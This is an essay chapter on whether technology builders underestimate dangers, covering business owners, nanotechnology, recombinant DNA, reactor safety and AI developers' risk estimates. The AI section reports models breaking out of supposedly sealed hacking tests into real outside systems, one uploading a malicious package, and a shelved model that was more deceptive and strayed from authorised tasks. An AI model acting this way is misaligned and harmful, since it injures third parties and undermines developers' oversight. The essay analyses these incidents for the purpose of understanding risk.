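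Earlier research had found that between half and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. That comparison is a bit unfair to the owners, since selling a business can be a success and the typical owner in the survey had already been in business for a year. The gap between 8.1 and 5.9 is harder to dismiss. If the owners had been reasoning carefully, those with more experience, education and money should have been more confident. But nine such advantages together explained only about 1% of the variation in the owners' estimates of their own odds, and poorly prepared owners were about as hopeful as well-prepared ones.

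These owners had strong reasons to get the answer right, since the typical one had put in a little over $20,000 and was working at least 60 hours a week. Cooper and colleagues suggest that this commitment may have been part of the problem, because people tend to talk up an option after choosing it. If so, making builders bear the losses from failure won't necessarily improve their forecasts, although it may still make the builders more careful.

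Cooper and colleagues recommended that owners consult board members, accountants and other outsiders who could assess their prospects with more detachment. This resembles the argument for a referee, except that an owner could ignore the advice. The researchers also saw an advantage in overconfidence, which may help people put in the hours that a new business needs. But they measured owners' hopes of success, and a shopkeeper who fails mostly hurts himself. The survey is evidence that committed people overestimate the benefit of a project, but it has no data on whether they underestimate the harm to others.

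### Scientists who worried more than the public

If liking a technology always hid its dangers, scientists who had chosen to work on it would see less of every risk than the public does. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (2007), Scheufele, Corley and colleagues tested this with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. They sent a questionnaire to the most highly cited American researchers in the field, of whom 363 replied, and asked 1,015 American adults identically worded questions by telephone.

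The scientists were more optimistic than the public about the benefits. They were also less worried about five of seven possible harms, such as the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices and the loss of jobs. But they were more worried about the other two, new forms of pollution and new health problems. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, 20% of the scientists and 15% of the public were concerned about pollution, while more than 30% of the scientists and 20% of the public were concerned about health problems.

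Scheufele attributed the scientists' worry to gaps in their knowledge. He said they were saying, "we don't know. The research hasn't been done." Scientists and policymakers had been arguing about the lack of safety studies, but most of the public had heard nothing about it. So the people closest to a technology can be the first to see a danger, because they know which questions nobody has answered.

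The scientists were more concerned about harms that a chemist or a biologist could investigate in a laboratory, and less concerned about harms that depend on what employers, governments or terrorists do with the product. The public may have exaggerated the second kind. Scientists may also be good at spotting the dangers their training covers and worse at spotting others, in which case the builders of a technology would judge the risk of a leak better than the risk of layoffs.

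*Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007), however, reported the more familiar result from Switzerland that same year, where the public was more worried than the experts. Its sample included only 46 experts, who were not chosen at random. The American sample was larger and more systematic, but it consisted of people who publish research, so it can't show what the makers of nanotechnology products thought.

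In the 1970s, molecular biologists asked for limits on their own work. They had learned to combine pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Paul Berg of Stanford and a group of colleagues feared the technique might make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics or carry cancer-causing genes into harmless microbes. It needed only benchtop equipment, so the experiments would take place in ordinary university laboratories in the middle of cities. David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recalled some experiments that "we didn't want to see … done at all". In 1974 the group published an open letter asking fellow scientists to hold off until someone had assessed the risks, and many of them did.

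In February 1975 the biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They recommended extending the pause and proposed a way to assess an experiment's risk and the containment facilities it would need. The following year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, based its official guidelines on these recommendations.

Asilomar is the best-known counterexample to the claim that builders underrate danger. Berg and his colleagues warned about recombinant DNA before any accident and accepted a delay to their own research. They may even have overrated the danger, since experiments went ahead without the disasters they had feared and the NIH relaxed its rules over the following years. But most of the people at Asilomar were academics, and the companies that would make fortunes from the technique had hardly begun to form, so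 the example doesn't show how a biotechnology firm with investors and a product would have judged the same experiments.

The scientists at Asilomar had taken the danger seriously, but they had also left out the public, whom an escaped microbe could have harmed. Nearly everyone there was a life scientist. On the evening that the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on whether the research should take place in his city. A review board of residents then met twice a week through the autumn of 1976 and questioned the scientists about their plans. The city let the work go ahead but added a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which the scientists had not proposed and the federal rules did not require.

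### How often reactors melt

Nuclear power allows a different kind of test, because experts published an accident probability that can be compared with what happened later. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission released the Reactor Safety Study, the first attempt to calculate the full range of accidents at nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, directed it. The Atomic Energy Commission had ordered the study while it was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, so it had a stake in a reassuring answer. Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

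Less than four years later, in March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had by then run for only about 500 reactor-years. If the study's estimate was right, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2.5%. That figure exaggerates the evidence that the study was too optimistic, because it comes from checking the estimate right after an accident. American plants have since run for well over 4,000 more reactor-years without another melt. In 5,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt would be 22% on the study's estimate, so a single melt is not strong evidence against it.

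The answer changes again when the count includes the rest of the world, where power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. One reactor melted at Chernobyl in 1986, and a tsunami led to melts in three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. Some of the fuel also melted in smaller accidents at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. The last column of the table gives the chance of seeing at least that many melts if the study's figure was right and the melts were independent.

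| What counts as a melt | Number | Observed rate | Chance if the study was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melts at American power reactors since Three Mile Island opened the record | 1 in about 5,000 reactor-years | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| Major accidents worldwide, with Fukushima as one | 3 in about 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Reactors that melted in those accidents | 5 in about 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
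| The same, plus the four smaller cases | 9 in about 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 | About 1 in 900,000 |

Both defenders and critics of the study can find support in the table. Defenders can point out that Rasmussen's team analysed two American plants, that Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design, and that several of the smaller cases involved early or experimental reactors. Critics can reply that Fukushima's reactors were of an American type. The three meltdowns there shared one cause, so they were not independent, and the 0.4% in the table exaggerates the evidence against the study. But a method that treats reactors one at a time will also miss the possibility that a single wave disables several of them.

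The rate in every row is three to nine times the study's rate. Unless the difference is bad luck, the study's rate was wrong, but the error is modest compared with that of NASA's managers, whose figure for the Shuttle was too low by a factor of more than a thousand. The study's rate was also calculated by specialists, most of whom did not build reactors for a living, so the error is only indirect evidence about builders' optimism.

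The Reactor Safety Study may have understated its uncertainty even if its central estimate was reasonable. A group of outside scientists chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study and reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The review was useful even though it offered no better estimate, because it showed how little anyone should rely on the existing one.

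A wide range makes an estimate hard to disprove. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, report that the study put the frequency of an accident like Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 reactor-years. Over 500 reactor-years, the high end implies two such accidents and the low end implies about a 1 in 50 chance of one, so almost nothing that happened in those years could have shown the estimate to be wrong.

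### The search for false alarms

Builders often answer a warning by pointing to earlier warnings that proved false. If most alarms about technology were false, builders who ignored them would usually be right, whatever their motives. Hansen and Tickner reviewed past alarms for the European Environment Agency to try to find out how many had been false. The agency had published a volume of case studies in 2001 about early warnings that governments had ignored. The volume's editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of governments acting on false alarms, but received none they considered suitable.

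Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had described as a false alarm. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce the risk and later evidence gave scientists at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at reviews by national bodies, and finally at individual studies.

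Only four of the 88 cases passed:

- the US government's plan in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came
- the warning labels that the United States required on the sweetener saccharin from 1977
- American regulators' reluctance to allow the irradiation of food to kill germs
- the US Department of Agriculture's decision in 1971 to have farmers plant extra corn, in case a crop disease returned

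Two of these, the flu and the corn disease, were not alarms about a technology. Of the remaining 84 cases, about 30 turned out to be real risks and a similar number were still in dispute. In the rest, no government had acted, the critics had looked at only one of several possible harms, or the regulation had traded one risk for another.

Acid rain was one of the real risks. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that it had damaged sensitive American forests, especially spruce and fir at high altitude, although some critics had claimed that it posed little or no threat to the country's forests. The programme also found no known damage to most forests. A warning can therefore be true and still exaggerate the harm, which a simple division into real and false risks doesn't show.

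Cox (2007), responding to an earlier version of the review in *Regulatory False Positives*, praises the idea but objects that the criteria label many uncertain risks as "real" when nobody has demonstrated any harm. His examples include treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and doubtful statistical associations as known causes. He argues that a researcher using rules like these could fail to find false alarms even if there were many.

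Even if we accept Hansen and Tickner's classification, the disputed cases leave the share of false alarms uncertain. Proving that something is harmless is very hard. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for things that are probably not carcinogenic. False alarms made up about 5% of the sample if none of the 30 or so disputed alarms was false, and nearly 40% if all of them were.

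Counting only cases in which a government acted also excludes some of the most damaging scares. In 1998 a small British study suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain had fallen in the meantime. Hansen and Tickner do not include this case among their four because no regulator restricted the vaccine. That is sensible in a study of overregulation, but it makes the review a poor guide to how often warnings are true.

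Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", but their sample can't support this. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books and reports, among them the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which selected cases to show that people worry too much. The agency's editors had chosen their own cases to show that governments react too late. Comparing the two lists can show how persuasive each side's examples are, but not how often each kind of mistake happens. The review does establish a narrower but useful point, that people who call a warning baseless are quite often wrong.

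### Why lists of disasters prove little

Suppose engineers develop 1,000 technologies, and the builders of each one correctly estimate a 1% chance of disaster. There will be about ten disasters, and before each one the builders will have said the technology was 99% safe. A historian who writes only about the disasters will describe many experts who seem to have given false reassurance, although all of them were right about the odds.

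Now suppose the builders are badly biased and the true chance of disaster is 5%. About 50 of the 1,000 technologies will cause disasters, but the historian has room for only ten and will write much the same book. To tell calibrated builders from biased ones, a reader would need to know how many technologies there were and how many did no harm, and nobody writes about the 950 or 990 harmless ones.

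Warnings that people heed cause a similar problem. If a builder sees a danger and fixes it, the accident doesn't happen, so nobody holds an inquiry that would show how good the builder's judgement was. A successful precaution can also look like a false alarm afterwards. No recombinant microbe escaped and caused an epidemic in the 1970s, but we can't tell from that alone whether the danger was small, the containment worked, or both.

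According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur took 31 public controversies about technology from between 1948 and 1971 and used about three decades of further knowledge to judge which of the warnings had proved true. An earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had already picked the cases for being controversial, so Mazur could not fill the list with examples that suited a thesis. The list still leaves out dangers that nobody warned about and those that builders fixed quietly. The study also measures the accuracy of people who raised alarms, not the accuracy of builders.

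A fair test of builders would need several things at once:

- a complete list of the technologies in some field, which someone made before the outcomes were known
- the builders' own probabilities, on record at the time, for a harm with a clear definition
- answers to the same question from people who had the same information but no stake
- enough years of follow-up for slow harms, such as cancer, to appear
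- a record of the precautions that people took, so that a danger they averted doesn't count as one that never existed

Each study in this section provides only part of the evidence. In the toxicology surveys, people with different employers answered the same question, but there was no outcome to check their answers against. The Reactor Safety Study published a probability before the accidents, but it is a single estimate. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg planned to follow the firms in their sample for two years and compare the owners' forecasts with what happened. Their plan comes closest to a full test, though it concerns business failure rather than danger.

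### Technologists, or anyone with a stake?

The available evidence suggests that overoptimism depends more on having a stake in the outcome than on profession. Most of the overconfident business owners ran shops and other ordinary firms. Toxicologists with broadly similar training gave different answers depending on who employed them, and nanotechnology researchers, who were as committed to technology as anyone, worried more than the public about toxic effects. If enthusiasm for technology were the main cause, it would be hard to explain why the shopkeepers were overoptimistic and the scientists partly avoided it.

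The stake can also be credit for a discovery or attachment to a past choice. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing their discoveries about nuclear fission, which could lead to a bomb. According to Issues in Science and Technology, physicists who wanted credit for their findings refused. And if Cooper and his colleagues are right about the business owners they studied, people will defend a choice simply because they made it. If so, nearly everyone who works on a large project has some stake in it, including the people who check it for safety.

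Critics can have a stake as well. Someone who has spent ten years warning about a technology has a reputation to protect and probably dislikes the technology, which by Finucane's reasoning would make its risks look larger and its benefits smaller. A judge should therefore have nothing to lose by reaching either verdict, and coming from outside the industry doesn't guarantee that.

The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form than its supporters usually give it. People who have committed themselves to a project tend to overrate its prospects, and they may be too quick to doubt evidence that it does harm. But their error ranges from perhaps nothing to a factor of a thousand, and sometimes they overestimate the danger instead, so an outsider has no standard correction to apply. For example, someone who assumed that builders always underrate danger, and so multiplied the biologists'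 fears in 1974 by ten, would have banned recombinant DNA.

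## How AI developers judge the dangers of AI

NASA's managers estimated the risk of losing a Shuttle to be a thousand times lower than their engineers did. Several heads of AI companies, by contrast, have warned that AI could threaten civilisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, collects some of their statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-wide disaster at 10–25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has described AI as a fundamental risk to civilisation.

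People who put the risk as high as 25% may still underrate it, although their estimates suggest otherwise. The true risk may be higher, and they may not mean what they say. A company can also announce an alarming number and then act as though the risk were zero.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known evidence about AI specialists in general is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had all published at one of six leading AI conferences or journals the year before. The survey had three versions of the question about extinction, and each respondent saw at most one.

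| Harm in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction, or disempowerment as severe and permanent | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The last row is also inconsistent with the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the researchers who read about loss of control gave higher figures, and the gap between the two means is larger than chance would usually produce. Perhaps a specific story makes a disaster easier to imagine. If a few extra words can double the median, the difference between 5% and 10% isn't very meaningful.

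Only 15% of the researchers who received the survey took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among those who declined. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that questions like these promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. If many others who dismiss the risk also declined, the results overstate researchers' concern. Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, and her colleagues kept their invitations vague to prevent this, and their checks found no large bias. Grace complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

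A bigger limitation is that the survey covers the field that developers hire from, and very few AI researchers decide what a leading company trains or releases. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms humans were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

Opinion seems to have shifted since 2023, when 35% of survey respondents said that slower progress would make them most hopeful about humanity's future and 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

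### Why experts disagree

Experts may disagree because the calmer ones don't know the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* with 111 AI experts, most of them academics. The respondents tended to fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can always switch off and another that expects advanced AI to behave like an agent with its own drives, including self-preservation.

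Many respondents were unfamiliar with basic ideas in AI safety. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew at least a fair amount about it. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which understates the experts' familiarity. Another is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among those who knew this idea well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

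Field concludes that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation. The cause could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in AI safety, so they were bound to be both knowledgeable and worried. Field also had respondents read a short passage, usually a warning about the dangers of technology, but it had no clear effect on their opinions.

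Longer exposure to the arguments had more effect on a different audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard on why advanced AI might kill everyone. Nine of the 15 who had known a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. But this audience had chosen to attend, and its median estimate was already about 50% before the talk. Soares also gave the talk whose effect the study measured.

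Field's survey provides no good evidence that an industry salary makes AI researchers complacent, although the toxicology surveys would lead one to expect people in industry to be calmer than academics. Industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks (3.57 versus 3.27 on a five-point scale), but the sample included only about 18 people from industry, so chance could easily produce a gap that small. The industry respondents were also slightly less likely to call safety work a waste of time. Unfamiliarity explains little about the views of the people who run the leading companies, because they have discussed these arguments for years.

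### Developers, the public and professional forecasters

Showing that developers underrate a danger requires a better estimate than theirs. The public seems more worried than the researchers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. These answers are hard to turn into a probability, because "somewhat likely" could mean 10% to one person and 60% to another. Asking people for numbers doesn't solve the problem. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked.

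The polls are more consistent about whether to slow AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls that year, 55% to 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Professional forecasters give much lower numbers than either group. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar (2023) describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events) and 89 experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes and debated their reasons. According to the institute's main report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the median superforecaster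 gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. The two groups' estimates hardly converged during the debate.

Several employees of AI developers have also given figures. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another researcher at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years above 10%, as Ball recounts in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high".

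| Who | Harm | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the same tournament | The same | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | AI leads to extinction | At least 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI wipes out humanity within ten years | More than 10% |
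| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | 10–25% |
| American adults, 2025 | AI destroys humanity | 53% think it at least somewhat likely |

The questions differ too much for an exact comparison. Amodei's wording is closest to the tournament's question about the death of a tenth of humanity, and his estimate ranges from about five to twelve times the superforecasters' figure. If the superforecasters are right, Amodei and his colleagues overrate the danger.

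The developers in the table are not a random sample, because an employee who thinks the risk is tiny has no reason to announce it and would get less attention for it. Field mentions Yann LeCun, who put the risk below 1% in 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. The table shows only that people can build AI and still see a large risk in it.

### A good record on progress

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that are settled soon, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. Their recent record on AI is also poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who writes about AI and included his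 own forecasts, estimates that what the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

Delivering a product in 18 months instead of six would be a big miss for a waiting customer, but researchers' forecasts have been off by decades. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

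Todd's scores cover predictions about test results, company revenue and the use of AI at work, but not predictions of harm. A chief executive who correctly foresees that a model will solve very hard mathematics problems may still have no idea whether it will deceive its users. The scores also come from a single period of unusually fast progress, which favors anyone who always predicts fast progress. Company leaders have a reason to do so, because such predictions attract investors.

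Errors about progress can lead to errors about danger. Forecasters who expected slow progress now have reason to raise their estimates of the danger. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also shows that a group can be accurate on average and still make a large error about a dangerous capability. The typical forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right about a test of advanced mathematics, but AI scored 20 percentage points above the forecast on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The following summer, models from several developers broke into other organisations' computers.

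### Why warn of catastrophe and keep building?

If Amodei's 10–25% estimate is sincere, his decision to build the technology needs an explanation. Many employees explain such work by a combination of fear and competition. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI might soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. They said that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

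Deseret News quotes Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic, who called building AI without knowing how to control it "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon says that executives express more fear in private than they do to the press. If Coxon is right, the figures they give publicly are lower than what they believe.

Signing the letter required little sacrifice, however, and committed no company to anything. The signatories asked only for the tools that would make a slowdown possible, although Deseret News describes the letter as a request to slow down until people can control the models. Someone frightened enough could also leave, as Coxon did, but most of the signatories stayed.

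A leader may also keep building out of confidence in their own company. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes the company's strategy as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. Altman reasoned similarly in 2015, when he wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start a more cautious company, and Musk later founded xAI.

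Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 20% risk of catastrophe if a rival builds the most powerful AI first, and a 15% risk if their own company does. They can build something with a 15% chance of ending civilisation and sincerely believe that they are making the world safer. Their case depends on the five-point difference, and this is the sort of comparison that people with a stake get wrong. Most of the business owners in the previous section thought their firms were more likely to succeed than similar ones, and AI companies can't all be safer than their rivals. If the executive's company is no more careful than its rival, its entry brings no benefit, and it does harm if it makes the others hurry.

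Critics often suspect that the warnings are advertising, because a product that might end civilisation must be very powerful and investors like powerful products. Philip Ball, a science writer, calls this "a kind of salesmanship" in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), but he doesn't think the people who give the warnings are insincere. The timing of some warnings supports him on their sincerity. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, and Musk gave his warning years before he founded xAI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to talk about the danger more freely. The employees' letter also seems unlikely to be advertising, since at least a quarter of those who signed it did so anonymously, by Deseret News's count.

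Ball's more serious complaint is that the industry is vain. He argues that it has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and has come to believe it. On this account, developers exaggerate the danger because they exaggerate their own power. Meanwhile, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already happening, such as fraud, faked political videos and AI-generated images of child abuse. Ball also objects that Hubinger's 10% seems "plucked out of thin air". That objection is fair, but it applies equally to the superforecasters' 0.38%, which looks more scientific only because it is given to two decimal places.

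The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor traced the alarm and the hype to the same belief. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, they accepted that self-interest explains some of the hype but thought that many researchers believed it. They complained that talk of imminent human-level AI had also directed a lot of money towards the "fanciful goal" of making such AI safe. That goal looks much less fanciful now that AI has advanced faster than most forecasts. But in a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that powerful AI will take decades to spread through the economy, and that people can keep control of it without drastic new policies. Todd's scoring gives them some support, because AI had not yet had a large effect on employment or economic output.

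If Ball or Narayanan and Kapoor are right, developers give too much weight to the risk of extinction and too little to more ordinary harms. The usual argument for a referee, which assumes that developers underestimate the dangers, would then be wrong at least about extinction. A referee who accepted the developers' list of dangers would make the same mistake they did.

Most leaders probably have mixed motives, which outsiders can't tell apart from their statements alone. Their reactions to a real limit would reveal more. A leader who builds only out of fear of rivals should welcome a limit that binds every company equally. One who trusts only their own company would want rules that keep it ahead, and one whose statements are advertising would support limits until they began to cost money.

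### Test environments that were not sealed

AI developers make many smaller judgements about safety, and some of these quickly prove wrong, whereas nobody can yet check a prediction of extinction. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to the company's own report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

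Anthropic's staff knew that a model with these skills could do harm, so they meant to test it in a simulation. But they underestimated the probability that the simulation was open to the outside world. They could easily have checked, for example by trying to reach an ordinary website from inside the test. The models entered the systems of people who had not agreed to take part, so outsiders bore some of the consequences of the mistake.

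Hendrix reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also intruded on other organisations' systems that year. OpenAI's model got out of a test that was supposed to be sealed and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who attributes this to ordinary carelessness. The safeguards that normally prevent hacking were off, the engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop the model. Anthropic, which justifies its existence on the grounds that it is more careful, had made much the same mistake.

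Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggests that this is partly because machine learning developed in businesses such as advertising and product recommendation, where failures do little harm, and its practitioners got used to calling a problem solved once a system worked in the laboratory. That habit is dangerous when the system being tested can attack other people's computers.

Calculating a failure rate from the four incidents would require knowing how many such tests Anthropic ran. If it ran 100,000, its staff may have been careful by the standards of most industries. But there are other signs that the company has been too optimistic about practical matters. In November, METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

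### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision about another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is evidence on the other side. The company had planned to release it in October 2026, but Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved it after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the decision, said the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

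This counts against the claim that checks inside a company never work, but it doesn't establish that they work well. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or wanders off its task, so safety and profit favored the same decision. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman had just backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it may have lost little from the delay. A model that customers love but that mainly puts other people at risk would be a harder test.

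### Which error the evidence supports

The leaders of AI developers who have estimated the probability of extinction give higher figures than typical AI researchers and far higher figures than the superforecasters. There is little sign, then, that these leaders set the probability too low, which is what people who argue for a referee usually assume about developers and disaster. People who talk about the end of civilisation also don't seem to underestimate how bad it would be. The leaders' figures could still be too low, but no one has a better estimate that would show this.

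The assumption holds up better for practical failures. At more than one company, the staff who ran the hacking tests trusted a barrier that wasn't there. Their mistake resembles NASA's confidence in its booster seals more than a doctrine about technology. Someone who worries too much about extinction could still worry too little about a network setting.

The evidence on benefits is limited. Company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic about the speed of progress, but fast progress doesn't guarantee the benefits they promise. Ball mentions a forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, and says drug developers find it hard to take seriously. If leaders believe such forecasts, they may accept too much danger for the sake of the benefits, even if they estimate the danger well.

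Leaders' statements and conduct best support the conclusion that they knowingly accept a large risk. By his own figures, Amodei is helping to build something with at least a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe. This may be reasonable if the risk would be just as high without his company, or it may show that he gives too little weight to everyone else who would suffer. We can't tell which from his estimate of the probability. An outside expert would tell him nothing new by putting the risk at 15%, but could have prevented a break-in by checking Anthropic's test environment for an internet connection.

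## Why developers without any bias could still take too much risk

Developers with no bias towards optimism could still take more risk than is good for everyone, because they may ignore harm to other people. Even if they care about everyone equally, the one that most underestimates a danger can act without the others. Competition can also lead developers to drop precautions that they would all rather keep. These problems have different remedies, and an outside referee is sometimes the wrong one.

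### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model. Success would earn it $10 billion. There is a 2% chance of failure, which would cost the developer $20 billion and other people $980 billion. Everyone agrees on these numbers.

The developer expects to gain 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4, so it releases the model. Society, including the developer, expects 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2. A better estimate of the danger might not change the developer's decision. If an evaluator proved that the chance of failure was 10%, the developer would still expect to gain 7. It would release the model at any risk below one in three, while society expects to gain only if the risk is below about 1%.

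Now suppose that success would also bring other people benefits worth 15. The expected value to society is then 0.98 × 25 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 4.5, so the release is a good idea, even though the developer still considered only itself. A developer that ignores an external cost therefore isn't necessarily taking too much risk, because it may also be ignoring larger external benefits. A referee that looked only at danger would see the same expected harm in both cases and might block both releases.

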